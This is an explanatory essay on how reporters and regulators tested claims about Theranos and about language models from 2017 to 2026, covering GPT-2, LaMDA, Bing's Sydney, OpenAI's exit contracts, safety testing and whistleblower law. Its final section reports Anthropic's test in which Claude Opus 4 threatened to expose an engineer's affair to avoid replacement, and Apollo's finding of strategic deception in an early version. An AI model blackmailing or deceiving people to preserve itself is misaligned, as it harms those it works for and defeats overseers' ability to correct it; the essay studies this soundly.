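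Theranos tried to stop the story before it appeared. Its lawyers, led by the prominent litigator David Boies, threatened the *Journal* and Carreyrou's sources with legal action, and private investigators watched some of the former employees. Holmes also appealed to Rupert Murdoch, whose company owned the *Journal* and who had invested $125 million in Theranos, but he declined to interfere. After publication, the company blamed "inexperienced and disgruntled former employees and industry incumbents" in a statement that Fortune quoted, and said the sources had never been in a position to understand its technology. That answer was weak in Rosendorff's case, because he had directed the laboratory. Theranos could have published comparison data but did not.

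Federal inspectors had access that no reporter could get. The Food and Drug Administration inspected Theranos in August and September 2015 and found that it was shipping its small blood container, which the agency considered a medical device, without the necessary clearance. In September, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which oversees clinical laboratories, began inspecting the company's main laboratory in California. In January 2016, CMS announced that deficiencies there posed immediate jeopardy to patient health and safety.

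The full inspection report, which became public that spring, supported Carreyrou's main findings with the company's own records. Theranos had used its proprietary Edison devices for only 12 of about 250 tests. In one month the devices had failed nearly a third of their quality checks, and one hormone test had failed 87 per cent of its checks. Theranos then voided two years of Edison results. In July 2016 CMS moved to revoke the laboratory's licence and ban Holmes from running a laboratory for two years. A jury convicted her of defrauding investors in 2022 but acquitted her on the charges concerning patients.

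Both inspections began before the *Journal* published its first article, so the article cannot have caused them, though the reporting behind it may have. Cheung had written to CMS with detailed allegations a few days before its inspectors arrived. Dark Daily reports that Holmes's defence lawyers later accused Carreyrou of prodding his sources to contact regulators, possibly biasing the agencies against the company. The *Journal* stood by his work. If the accusation is true, the inspectors were not wholly independent of the newspaper, because both had started with the same sources. But the quality-control failures were in the laboratory's own data, so a reporter could not have created them.

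An earlier inspection, conducted without informants, had missed the problem. According to *Bad Blood*, a state inspector visited the laboratory in December 2013 and never saw the room that held the Edisons. The later inspection was therefore probably thorough because of Carreyrou and his sources, and publication then likely made it hard for Theranos to settle the matter quietly. Without their work, the company would probably still have failed eventually, since its device did not work as advertised, but more patients would have received unreliable results in the meantime.

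### What the reporters needed from others

In three of the four cases, a government body confirmed the central technical point. The Strategic Bombing Survey counted radiation deaths, the federal health laboratory matched the nerve agent, and the CMS inspectors opened the Edison's quality records. Reporters had found it earlier by talking to people the organisation under scrutiny did not control, such as patients in Hiroshima and former employees of Theranos. At Asilomar there was no such hidden fact to uncover, and the main scientific question needed further experiments.

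The terms of access differed more than the amount. Laurence and the reporters at Asilomar accepted conditions, but the Army could change what Laurence wrote, and no rival reporter saw the test explosion or flew to Nagasaki with him. The scientists at Asilomar controlled only the date of publication, and 16 competing reporters heard the same sessions. A reporter who left out the complaints about the final vote would have risked another paper printing them. Burchett, Hersh and Carreyrou accepted no such conditions and, as a result, had to work without the best technical evidence. This left room for mistakes, such as Burchett's claim about poisonous gas.

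The evidence that reporting changed the outcome is strongest for Theranos, where the *Journal*'s sources also gave information to regulators. There is reasonably good evidence that reporting affected the timing of Nixon's review, but only weak evidence that it affected the conclusions. In the other two cases, publicity mostly affected opinions of decisions already made. All four cases are famous, and Burchett, Hersh and Carreyrou are famous largely because they were right. Reporters who raised false alarms about secret research, or who missed real dangers, are much less well documented, so these cases cannot be used to estimate how often outsiders' warnings are correct.

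## Reporters test early language models, 2017 to 2023

In a well-documented false alarm in the summer of 2017, news outlets around the world reported that Facebook had shut down two chatbots because they had invented their own language. Over the next six years, reporters dealt with several more startling claims about language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce their own. These systems were far weaker than those of 2026. How much reporters could establish about them depended largely on whether other people could use the same system.

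### Facebook's negotiating bots

Facebook researchers wanted to build programs that could bargain, so they gave two bots a set of books, hats and balls to divide and made each bot value the items differently. The bots first learned from negotiations between people, then practised against each other and earned points for good deals. In June 2017, the World Economic Forum's *A Facebook chatbot recently created its own non-human language* reported that when the bots practised freely, their messages drifted away from human language, until some consisted of ordinary English words repeated in an order that made no sense to a reader.

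"There was no reward to sticking to English language," explained Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, quoted in The Week's *Facebook shuts down experiment after AI invents own language*. The training did not discourage garbled messages that got as good a deal as proper sentences. The team fixed the problem by letting only one bot keep learning and leaving its partner as it was after training on human conversations.

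By August the story had become much more dramatic. TheBlaze's *Facebook shuts down AI robots after they begin speaking their own language* (2017) reported that the company had ended the experiment after the programs began using a language only they knew. But its cited source, the Independent, also quoted the researcher Mike Lewis as saying the team wanted bots that could talk to people, and the newspaper stated that nobody had panicked. The Indian fact-checking site BOOM later described how some outlets had reported a change to the program as an emergency shutdown.

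The alarming stories about Facebook's bots were right that the bots had stopped using normal English and that the researchers had put an end to it. They were wrong only about the motive, and a reporter could have found the real one without a leak or an inside source. The researchers had published a paper, and Towards Data Science's *The truth behind Facebook AI inventing a new language* pointed out that anyone could download the system and run it. The coverage had no effect on the experiment, because the team had changed the training before the stories appeared.

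A more interesting result that got less attention was that the bots learned to feign interest in an item so they could later give it up as if making a sacrifice. According to eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, people who negotiated with the bots could not tell they were dealing with machines.

### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that the company trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. OpenAI published a technical paper and a version of the model less than a tenth that size, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It feared people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate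 others online and automate spam.

The company called its decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong and that some researchers could already reproduce the model. It also disclosed that its staff had chosen the sample texts by hand. GPT-2 produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics and could do badly on technical ones. The published samples were therefore poor evidence of how the model usually wrote.

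Little of this doubt reached the headlines. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had emailed selected journalists under an embargo, which is why so many stories appeared on the day of the announcement. *Wired* ran the headline "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public", and the *Guardian* told its readers to brace for the robot apocalypse. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained that journalists had got early access to the results while no researcher he knew of had seen the large model. Reporters could judge whether GPT-2's prose was convincing, but the case for keeping the model secret depended on how far it was ahead of other models and how easily someone could copy it, which they were less able to judge.

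OpenAI's representatives later said they had never meant to suggest they knew the model was dangerous, only that they could not be sure it was safe. The Next Web blamed the company for putting news about one model and an argument about publishing AI research in the same email. It also blamed reporters, whose articles were often more careful than their headlines.

Some critics thought OpenAI had wanted the alarm. Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher, accused it of using the danger as clickbait. Zachary Lipton, another machine learning researcher, took a more moderate view in an essay that Zeus News reproduced. He considered the risk real, since he had trained a network in 2015 to write fake product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. But he saw GPT-2 as a normal step that any of dozens of laboratories might have taken within a month or two, so he thought withholding it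 achieved nothing. Mitchell (2019), in *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?*, objected that OpenAI had presented GPT-2 as research, yet nobody could verify the published results without the model and its data.

The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. OpenAI's own argument for withholding GPT-2 allowed that others might copy it. The company hoped to limit how many groups did so at first and to give everyone else time to discuss what to do. Withholding the model also left OpenAI free to release it later, whereas it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. The dispute was therefore largely about how long the delay would last, which outsiders could investigate by trying to build the model themselves.

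Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, announced in June 2019 that he had replicated OpenAI's GPT-2. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI and followed its paper as closely as he could. But in *Addendum*, a follow-up, he conceded that his model was much weaker and that his evaluation had been flawed, partly because he had let training and test data mix. The comparison used perplexity, which is roughly the number of words that remain plausible when a model predicts the next one. On one standard test, GPT-2 scored 8.6 and his model scored 109.5. Leahy learned this with help from OpenAI and decided not to release his model.

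In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University who had no previous experience with language models, replicated OpenAI's GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2* describes how they adapted the code of another laboratory's model and, like OpenAI, collected web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Google provided the computing for the training, worth about $50,000. Their model got scores similar to GPT-2's on most tests. It was not an exact copy, because OpenAI had not said precisely how it filtered its data and the students had been unable to reach the original researchers.

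The students released their model. They argued that secrecy no longer offered much protection because so many people could replicate GPT-2, and that such models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), people were still downloading the students' dataset nearly 500,000 times a month.

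OpenAI had reported that same August that it knew of more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had yet released a full-size model. The replications supported Lipton's view that many others could build one. About six months passed before a comparable model became public, which supported OpenAI's view that a delay was possible.

It was harder to tell whether the delay had prevented any harm. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of readers in one group considered GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. But a person had picked the better samples, as a propagandist might, so the result did not show how credible the model's unaided output was. Mitchell prompted a smaller version of GPT-2 with a false statement about vaccines and autism, and needed several attempts to get a coherent passage, which cited two real scientific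 papers that had nothing to do with vaccines or autism.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, it wrote that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse but could not be aware of every threat. Another group of partners had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. The lack of known misuse was weak evidence of safety, because few people had access to the full model before then and machine-written text is hard to spot. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of GPT-2's output, a rate the company considered too low to rely on by itself.

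In November, OpenAI described the release as the last step of an original plan to publish the model in stages. In February, however, it had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It adopted staged release in May, and gave other groups' progress in replicating GPT-2 as one of its reasons for publishing a larger version. OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) instead explains the stages as a way to allow time between releases to study risks and benefits. Both reasons probably played a part. Even without the February headlines, OpenAI would have gained little by holding GPT-2 back much longer, since other developers had begun to release larger models.

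### Karen Hao's access to OpenAI

While OpenAI was still withholding GPT-2, it let Karen Hao of *MIT Technology Review* spend three days at its offices in August 2019. She kept control of her text, unlike William Laurence, who needed the Army's clearance for his articles on the atomic bomb. She also interviewed nearly three dozen people, including current and former employees, so she did not have to rely on what the company chose to show her.

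Hao's article, "The messy, secretive reality behind OpenAI's bid to save the world", appeared in February 2020. She reported that competition and the need for money had eroded the openness that OpenAI had built its reputation on. Readers could check part of this against public facts from 2019, when the company created a for-profit arm, accepted a $1 billion investment from Microsoft and withheld GPT-2. Her account of secrecy among staff relied more on unnamed sources.

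By Hao's account, OpenAI then refused to speak to her for three years. She told Big Think that the company did not respond when she published *Empire of AI*, a critical book about it, in 2025. Shortly before publication, its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly recommended two forthcoming books he had taken part in. Hao's was the only other one on the subject, and she took his remark as advice not to read hers. She said the remark brought her book a good deal of attention.

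A company has no duty to give interviews, and OpenAI's silence did not stop the article or the book. But a reporter without access has less chance to put claims to the company and correct mistakes before publication. Other reporters can also see what happened to Hao and may soften their articles to avoid the same treatment. Her case shows that this risk is real but not how often it changes what reporters write, since there is little record of articles they toned down or never proposed.

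### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In June 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, told the *Washington Post* that LaMDA, an unreleased system Google used to build chatbots, was sentient, meaning that it had feelings or experiences of its own. Lemoine had started talking to LaMDA the previous autumn to test whether it produced discriminatory or hateful language. Tiku (2022) reported in *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* that Lemoine reached his conclusion as a priest and only afterwards tried to support it with experiments.

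In April Lemoine had sent Google's executives a document with extracts from his conversations. In one, LaMDA produced text describing a deep fear of being turned off and comparing it to death. Two senior managers looked into his claim and rejected it. Google then put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules. According to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, he had hired a lawyer to defend LaMDA's right to exist and had spoken to a member of a congressional committee.

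Lemoine and a collaborator assembled the published interview from several sessions with LaMDA. They edited some of their own questions for readability but said they had left LaMDA's answers unchanged. These changes weaken the evidence considerably, because a language model's answer depends on everything that comes before it. Readers could not tell exactly what had prompted each answer or what the editors had left out. The published questions were also leading. Early on, Lemoine told LaMDA that he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true.

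Lemoine invited Tiku to try LaMDA. She asked whether it ever thought of itself as a person, and it replied that it thought of itself as an AI-powered dialog agent. Lemoine told her that she had not treated it like a person, so it had given the answer it thought she wanted. Tiku tried again, phrasing her messages as he advised, and the exchange became fluent. When she asked for bold ideas about climate change, LaMDA suggested public transport, eating less meat, buying food in bulk and reusable bags.

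Lemoine's explanation of the first session undermines his evidence. If LaMDA tended to give people the answers they seemed to want, it would have told him it was a person whether or not it had feelings.

Google's position was also difficult for outsiders to check. Its spokesman, Brian Gabriel, said there was "lots of evidence" against sentience but did not set it out for Tiku. He said instead that such systems imitate the kinds of exchanges found in millions of sentences. Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*, found AI researchers almost united against Lemoine. Most had never used LaMDA and relied on their general knowledge of language models. People have written a great deal about the fear of death, and a model trained on that writing can produce similar text without being afraid. This was a good reason to reject Lemoine's evidence,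 but it did not test whether LaMDA had feelings.

The article started a wide public argument, but Google had rejected the claim before publication and did not change its position. The company dismissed Lemoine in July.

### Kevin Roose and Bing

In February 2023 Microsoft opened a new chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of testers. One of them was Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, who talked to it for about two hours on the evening of 14 February. Two days later the newspaper published his column and the full transcript.

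Roose had pushed the chatbot away from ordinary searches. He asked it about its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of their personality that people hide. It wrote about destructive acts such as hacking computers and spreading misinformation. Later it gave its name as Sydney, wrote that it loved him and insisted that he was unhappy in his marriage. When he tried to change the subject, it returned to declaring its love.

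On 17 February Microsoft limited the chatbot to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* gives as the reason that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model, and does not mention Roose. The company had already acknowledged this problem, and OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) linked the limits to a series of incidents involving researchers and journalists. Roose's article was the most prominent of these and may well have hurried the decision, but Microsoft would probably have limited long conversations anyway, because other testers were also publishing strange exchanges.

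Users asked for longer conversations, and Microsoft soon began to loosen the limits, raising them to six turns per session and 60 per day. In an announcement quoted by TipRanks, the company said it had set the original limits in response to "a handful of cases".

Roose's transcript was much stronger evidence than Lemoine's. It included his questions in order, so readers could see where he had led the chatbot and where it had gone on without encouragement. Readers could not have judged its repeated declarations of love, for example, from a few extracts. Thousands of other people could also use Bing, and some had obtained similar behaviour, so nobody had to rely on Roose's word alone. Microsoft did not dispute the exchange and changed the product within a day of its publication.

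But one conversation could not show how often the chatbot behaved this way. Roose had chosen unusual questions and continued for far longer than most users did. Microsoft said that only about 1% of conversations reached 50 messages, but it did not publish a count of disturbing conversations. Even if these were rare, a popular product could produce many of them, since 1% of a million conversations is 10,000. The new limits also made it harder for outsiders to estimate the rate, because they could no longer hold a conversation as long as Roose's.

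The transcript also could not show whether the chatbot felt anything. Its declarations of love were weak evidence, as LaMDA's statements about fear had been, because human writing is full of both. The complete transcript established what the chatbot had written, but readers could not examine the computation that produced it. They also did not know for certain which model had written it until March, when Microsoft confirmed that the new Bing had been running on OpenAI's GPT-4.

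## Leaked documents and changed company rules, 2024 and 2025

Reporters could see what a model wrote by talking to LaMDA or Bing, but in 2024 and 2025 they depended on insiders to learn how a company treated its staff or how carefully it prepared a launch. Some insiders handed over company documents, while others gave only their own accounts, usually on condition of anonymity. Companies changed their rules within days when reporters had the documents, but generally replied that their practice was sound when reporters had only unnamed sources.

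If an unnamed employee complains that safety testing was rushed, the company can answer that it was thorough enough, and readers cannot tell who is right. A leaked contract has exact wording, so the company has to either deny that it is genuine or defend its terms. Anyone who signed the same contract can confirm that it is genuine, and an employment lawyer who has never met the source can judge whether the terms are normal.

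### OpenAI's exit contracts

OpenAI, like many start-ups, paid its staff largely in equity, a share in the company's value. Equity vests in stages, and employees normally keep whatever has vested when they leave. OpenAI made this conditional on signing a general release within 60 days of leaving. A general release is usually just a promise not to sue, but OpenAI's version also forbade the employee to criticise the company for the rest of their life, or to reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the terms, could lose vested equity often worth millions of dollars.

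The secrecy clause hid the contract well because most people who knew its terms had promised not to mention them. Outsiders could also mistake their silence for a sign that former staff had no complaints. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, left without signing and confirmed publicly that this had cost him a large sum. On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper (2024) reported in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that she had seen the agreement itself.

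OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Piper's sources took this to be a new policy. When she asked whether it was, a spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality." But the contract still worked as a threat, which could keep people quiet even if the company never carried it out.

The next day the chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He wrote that he had not known about it and was embarrassed. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had caught it about a month earlier.

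On 22 May Vox published a second report, with company documents relevant to these statements. Kwon had signed a separation letter that required departing staff to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested equity. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. The incorporation papers of the company that held OpenAI's equity gave OpenAI several ways to cancel a former employee's holdings or block their sale. Altman had signed them three times, and they were dated 10 April 2023.

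The signatures show that Altman could have learned of the clauses, but not that he read them, as chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers prepare. The separation letter is stronger evidence about Kwon, because it stated the condition outright. Other staff understood the threat. That spring an OpenAI representative had warned an employee who wanted more time to review the papers that refusing to sign "could impact your equity".

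OpenAI did not answer Vox's question about the contradiction. In 2025 twelve former employees asked the court to let them comment on Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). One of them, Todor Markov, alleged in a court declaration that Altman had lied to staff about what he knew. Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor, and the signed papers alone cannot prove or disprove his allegation.

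The documents also showed how hard OpenAI had pressed people to sign. In two cases the exit papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one former employee found a lawyer and refused to sign, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and told him he would be unable to sell it. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so staff could sell them only at tender offers, occasional sales to investors that the company arranged. Anyone excluded from these would still own the equity but could not sell it. Altman's statement that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity could therefore be true even though former employees were under financial pressure to sign.

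On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed. According to CNBC, it also promised not to enforce non-disparagement terms or non-solicitation terms, which typically restrict recruiting former colleagues. It also removed non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers.

The equity provision had lasted about five years, and OpenAI abandoned it within a week of the first article. If Kwon's account is right, the company might have rewritten the provision anyway. But its staff were still enforcing the seven-day deadline that spring, and the reporting very probably caused the general release from non-disparagement, which came only after Vox had obtained the signed papers.

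### What stayed in force

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI had released most former staff from these clauses. The company kept the clauses that were mutual, in which it had also promised not to criticise the employee. Ordinary confidentiality agreements still applied.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post from shortly after the release, estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the exit agreements. Only five had publicly reported being released. This is weak evidence that OpenAI had released few people, because most had no particular reason to announce it. One former employee who wanted to announce it had to ask OpenAI for permission, because the contract still forbade any mention of its existence. Several people on the post's list had gone on to evaluate or regulate AI, where a secret promise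 not to criticise a leading laboratory would be a serious conflict of interest.

Beth Barnes, who runs METR, wrote in a reply to the post that OpenAI had released her by email, although the original agreement required both sides to sign any change. She had signed the exit agreement but assumed that it did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. In her experience, confidentiality agreements did more to discourage criticism, because they cover anything someone saw inside the company. She also described informal pressure, such as a laboratory becoming less keen to collaborate with a critic. If she is right, the release let former staff share their opinions of OpenAI but not the internal evidence behind them.

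Former staff still needed OpenAI's cooperation to sell their equity. In late May, one of them asked the company when it would exclude people from tender offers, according to correspondence that CNBC (2024) obtained. OpenAI told CNBC that it had offered all eligible current and former employees the same price. But in at least two earlier sales, current employees could sell up to $10 million of equity and former employees only $2 million.

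CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reported that in June OpenAI gave current and former employees the same limit on stock sales and allowed former staff who had joined competitors to take part. OpenAI also promised not to enforce a provision that let it force people to sell their equity back. Current employees would still come first if people wanted to sell more shares than investors had agreed to buy.

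A stock sale that December let outsiders check whether OpenAI had kept its promise. Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday*, cited an unnamed source who said that about 400 current and former employees could each sell up to $10 million of stock to the Japanese investor SoftBank. If demand to sell was too high, former employees were guaranteed only $2 million in sales. If the source was right, OpenAI had applied both the new limit and the exception it had announced.

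### The "Right to Warn" letter

"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter published in June 2024, opposed broad confidentiality agreements. Kokotajlo was one of its thirteen signatories. Six others, all from OpenAI, withheld their names.

They asked AI companies to accept four principles. Companies would stop forbidding criticism about risk and would not punish it by withholding vested equity. They would create an anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They would let staff discuss risks in public as long as trade secrets stayed protected. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

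Only the last of these would clearly let a reporter see internal evidence. It is also the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee can misjudge a risk or reveal details that help a rival or an attacker. The signatories partly answered this objection by agreeing that staff should use the anonymous process first, once an adequate one existed. They did not say who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed.

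In July whistleblowers took the dispute over OpenAI's contracts to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Whistleblowers File SEC Complaint over NDAs* summarises their seven-page letter, which the *Washington Post* had seen. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations to the commission, required the company's consent before staff gave confidential information to federal authorities, and made staff waive the financial rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make such disclosures. The documents in Vox had already shown that OpenAI used very broad terms, but leaks could not settle the legal question of whether those terms broke securities rules.

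### Reports of shortened safety testing

The *Washington Post* also reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date. "We basically failed at the process," an unnamed source told the newspaper. According to the *Post*, the tests for severe risks took one week. A member of the team responsible for those tests said that the week had been enough to complete them, but that the schedule had been squeezed and the company was rethinking its approach. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

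In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing eight people familiar with the work, reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test new models, down from months. Testers had spent about six months on GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were found only after two months of testing. The newspaper also said that testers often examined an earlier version of a model than the one released to the public. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. OpenAI described the earlier versions as basically identical to the final ones.

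The two sides disagreed more about what testers could achieve in the time available than about how much time they had. Automated tests may cover more in a week than people once covered in a month, so a shorter period does not prove that testing got worse. But somebody has to know what the automated tests should look for, and the GPT-4 tester's experience suggests that some dangers emerge only when people explore a model for a long time. To judge whether testing got worse, an outsider would need a record of which tests OpenAI ran, on which version, and with what results, but neither newspaper published one.

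Neither article clearly led to longer testing. Four days after the *Financial Times* report, OpenAI published an updated version of its rules for assessing severe risks, which gave automated tests a larger role so that assessment could keep up with more frequent releases. The change favoured speed, and the company had probably planned it before the article appeared. Other companies also continued to run short tests, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5 later in 2025. OpenAI may have improved its procedures internally after the *Post*'s story, but outsiders could not confirm this.

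### Meta's chatbot rules

On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported on Meta's internal standards for its chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages that the company's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved. The standards allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children, to write arguments that demeaned people because of their race, and to produce false information if they labelled it as false.

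Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. After Reuters asked about it, but before the article appeared, the company removed the passages on romantic conversation with children. Its spokesman Andy Stone called them erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies. This is hard to reconcile with the number of departments that had approved them. Meta left unchanged some other passages that Reuters had questioned, and it declined to provide the revised document, so outsiders could not check the new wording.

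In April the *Wall Street Journal* had already tested Meta's chatbots with accounts registered to minors, and the chatbots had engaged in sexual role-play. Meta dismissed the tests as so contrived that they were hypothetical, although it added some restrictions. It could not dismiss its own rules that way. The rules showed what Meta had decided to allow, and the tests showed that its chatbots could behave like this in practice, but neither showed how often ordinary children had such conversations.

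Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, announced an inquiry the day after the Reuters article and asked Meta for drafts of the rules and the names of those responsible for them. At the end of August, Meta said it would train its chatbots to avoid romance and subjects such as self-harm in conversations with teenagers. Reuters' questions clearly caused the first deletion, because Meta acted before the public or the Senate knew of the document. The later training had more than one cause, since state attorneys general were also pressing AI companies to protect children.

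These cases support the view that documents are more effective than unnamed sources, but some of the changes were also easier to make than others. OpenAI and Meta could end much of the criticism by deleting text, while longer safety tests would have delayed products in a competitive market. OpenAI also had to reassure its current employees, whose equity was subject to the same terms. A leaked testing schedule might have embarrassed OpenAI without persuading it to delay a launch.

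### What whistleblower law protects

California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), a law on advanced AI, on 29 September 2025. It has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) presents the law's whistleblower protections as a response to concerns raised by staff at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

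SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its new whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This group includes a safety tester but probably not a salesperson who happens to see an alarming report. An earlier version of the bill would also have protected contractors, but that protection was dropped while the bill was before the California Legislature.

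A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law's transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

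The employee may take the information to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include reporters or independent evaluators, so SB 53 does not stop a company from forbidding its staff to give them confidential material. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, and this limit also matters to people like them. Staff outside the covered group can still report violations of law under an older section of California's Labor Code, but that section also mainly covers disclosures to authorities and within the company.

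SB 53 would not cover most of the disclosures that changed company rules in 2024 and 2025. The OpenAI exit papers leaked to Vox revealed an employment practice, and Meta's chatbot rules fell far below the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk. The law is better suited to reports of rushed testing, because it requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A covered employee who reasonably believes that hurried tests broke the framework can report this to the Attorney General, who can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

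The protection is fairly strong for those who qualify. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who raised a concern, and share reports each quarter with officers and directors who are not accused in them. Luskin (2025) credits the law for these internal channels and for requiring companies to tell employees their rights, but finds its whistleblower provisions inadequate overall.

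Even if an employee successfully reports a danger to the state, the report may never reach the public, so reporters and outside researchers may be unable to examine the danger. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law. From January 2027 the Attorney General must publish an annual summary, but it can include only anonymised and combined information.

Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover contractors as well as employees, and the danger they report could be smaller than the catastrophic risk that California's law requires. Like California's law, it would protect reports to government bodies, Congress and people inside the company, but would not give staff a general right to take confidential evidence to the press.

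## Laboratories announce alarming results themselves, May 2025 to July 2026

Employees leaked OpenAI's contracts and Meta's chatbot rules because the companies had not published them. Companies have also volunteered alarming news about their own models. Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic announced that a model had attempted blackmail in a test, that hackers had used its product to run most of an espionage campaign, and that a new model was too dangerous to sell to the public. Outsiders, who usually worry that a company is hiding a danger, also had to ask whether Anthropic was exaggerating one. Even an accurate claim could mislead people who did not know the conditions attached to it.

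### The blackmail test

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with a 120-page system card. In it, Anthropic describes a group of tests in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. The model could read emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an extramarital affair. Anthropic also instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and sharing its values, and did so more often when they implied that the new system had different values.

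Anthropic had built the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When it had other options, it strongly preferred milder ones, such as emailing pleas to the people making the decision. The 84% figure is therefore the rate for one very unusual situation. Anthropic did not give the number of runs behind it. With 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval would be about 76% to 90%. More runs would narrow that range but would not show how often the model would blackmail anyone during ordinary office work.

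Most articles explained the setting, but their headlines often left it out. *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (Nolan, 2025) mentioned the fictional test in the first line of its summary but not in its headline. Ynetnews' *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators* also described the fictional company in its text, but its headline was inaccurate because the engineer was an invented character, not one of the model's creators. PC Gamer put the 84% in its headline, where it looked like a general rate. IBTimes UK's *New Claude Opus 4 Model 'Threatened to Expose Engineers' in Shutdown Test* was clearer because its headline mentioned a test and its text explained that the model had no ethical alternative. Someone who read only the other headlines could easily have believed that Opus 4 had blackmailed an Anthropic employee.

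The test was still useful, because a company should learn how a model behaves under pressure before a customer accidentally creates that pressure. According to IBTimes UK, an Anthropic researcher said that other companies' models did the same. Outsiders could check this themselves, since Opus 4 and its competitors were on sale and the scenario was easy to imitate.

Another result in the system card was more worrying and harder to check. Apollo Research, which Anthropic had hired to test an early version of Opus 4, found that it engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. Apollo advised against deploying that version, even inside the company. Anthropic attributed most of the problem to the early version's tendency to follow harmful instructions, which it said it had since largely corrected. But it had no results from Apollo on the finished model, and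 relied on its own similar tests to conclude that the model behaved roughly like others on the market.

The publicity did not affect the release, because Opus 4 was already on sale when the articles appeared. Anthropic had also given it stricter safeguards than any earlier model. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) explains that the company did so largely because the model might help people make nuclear or biological weapons, not because of the blackmail.

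### The espionage report

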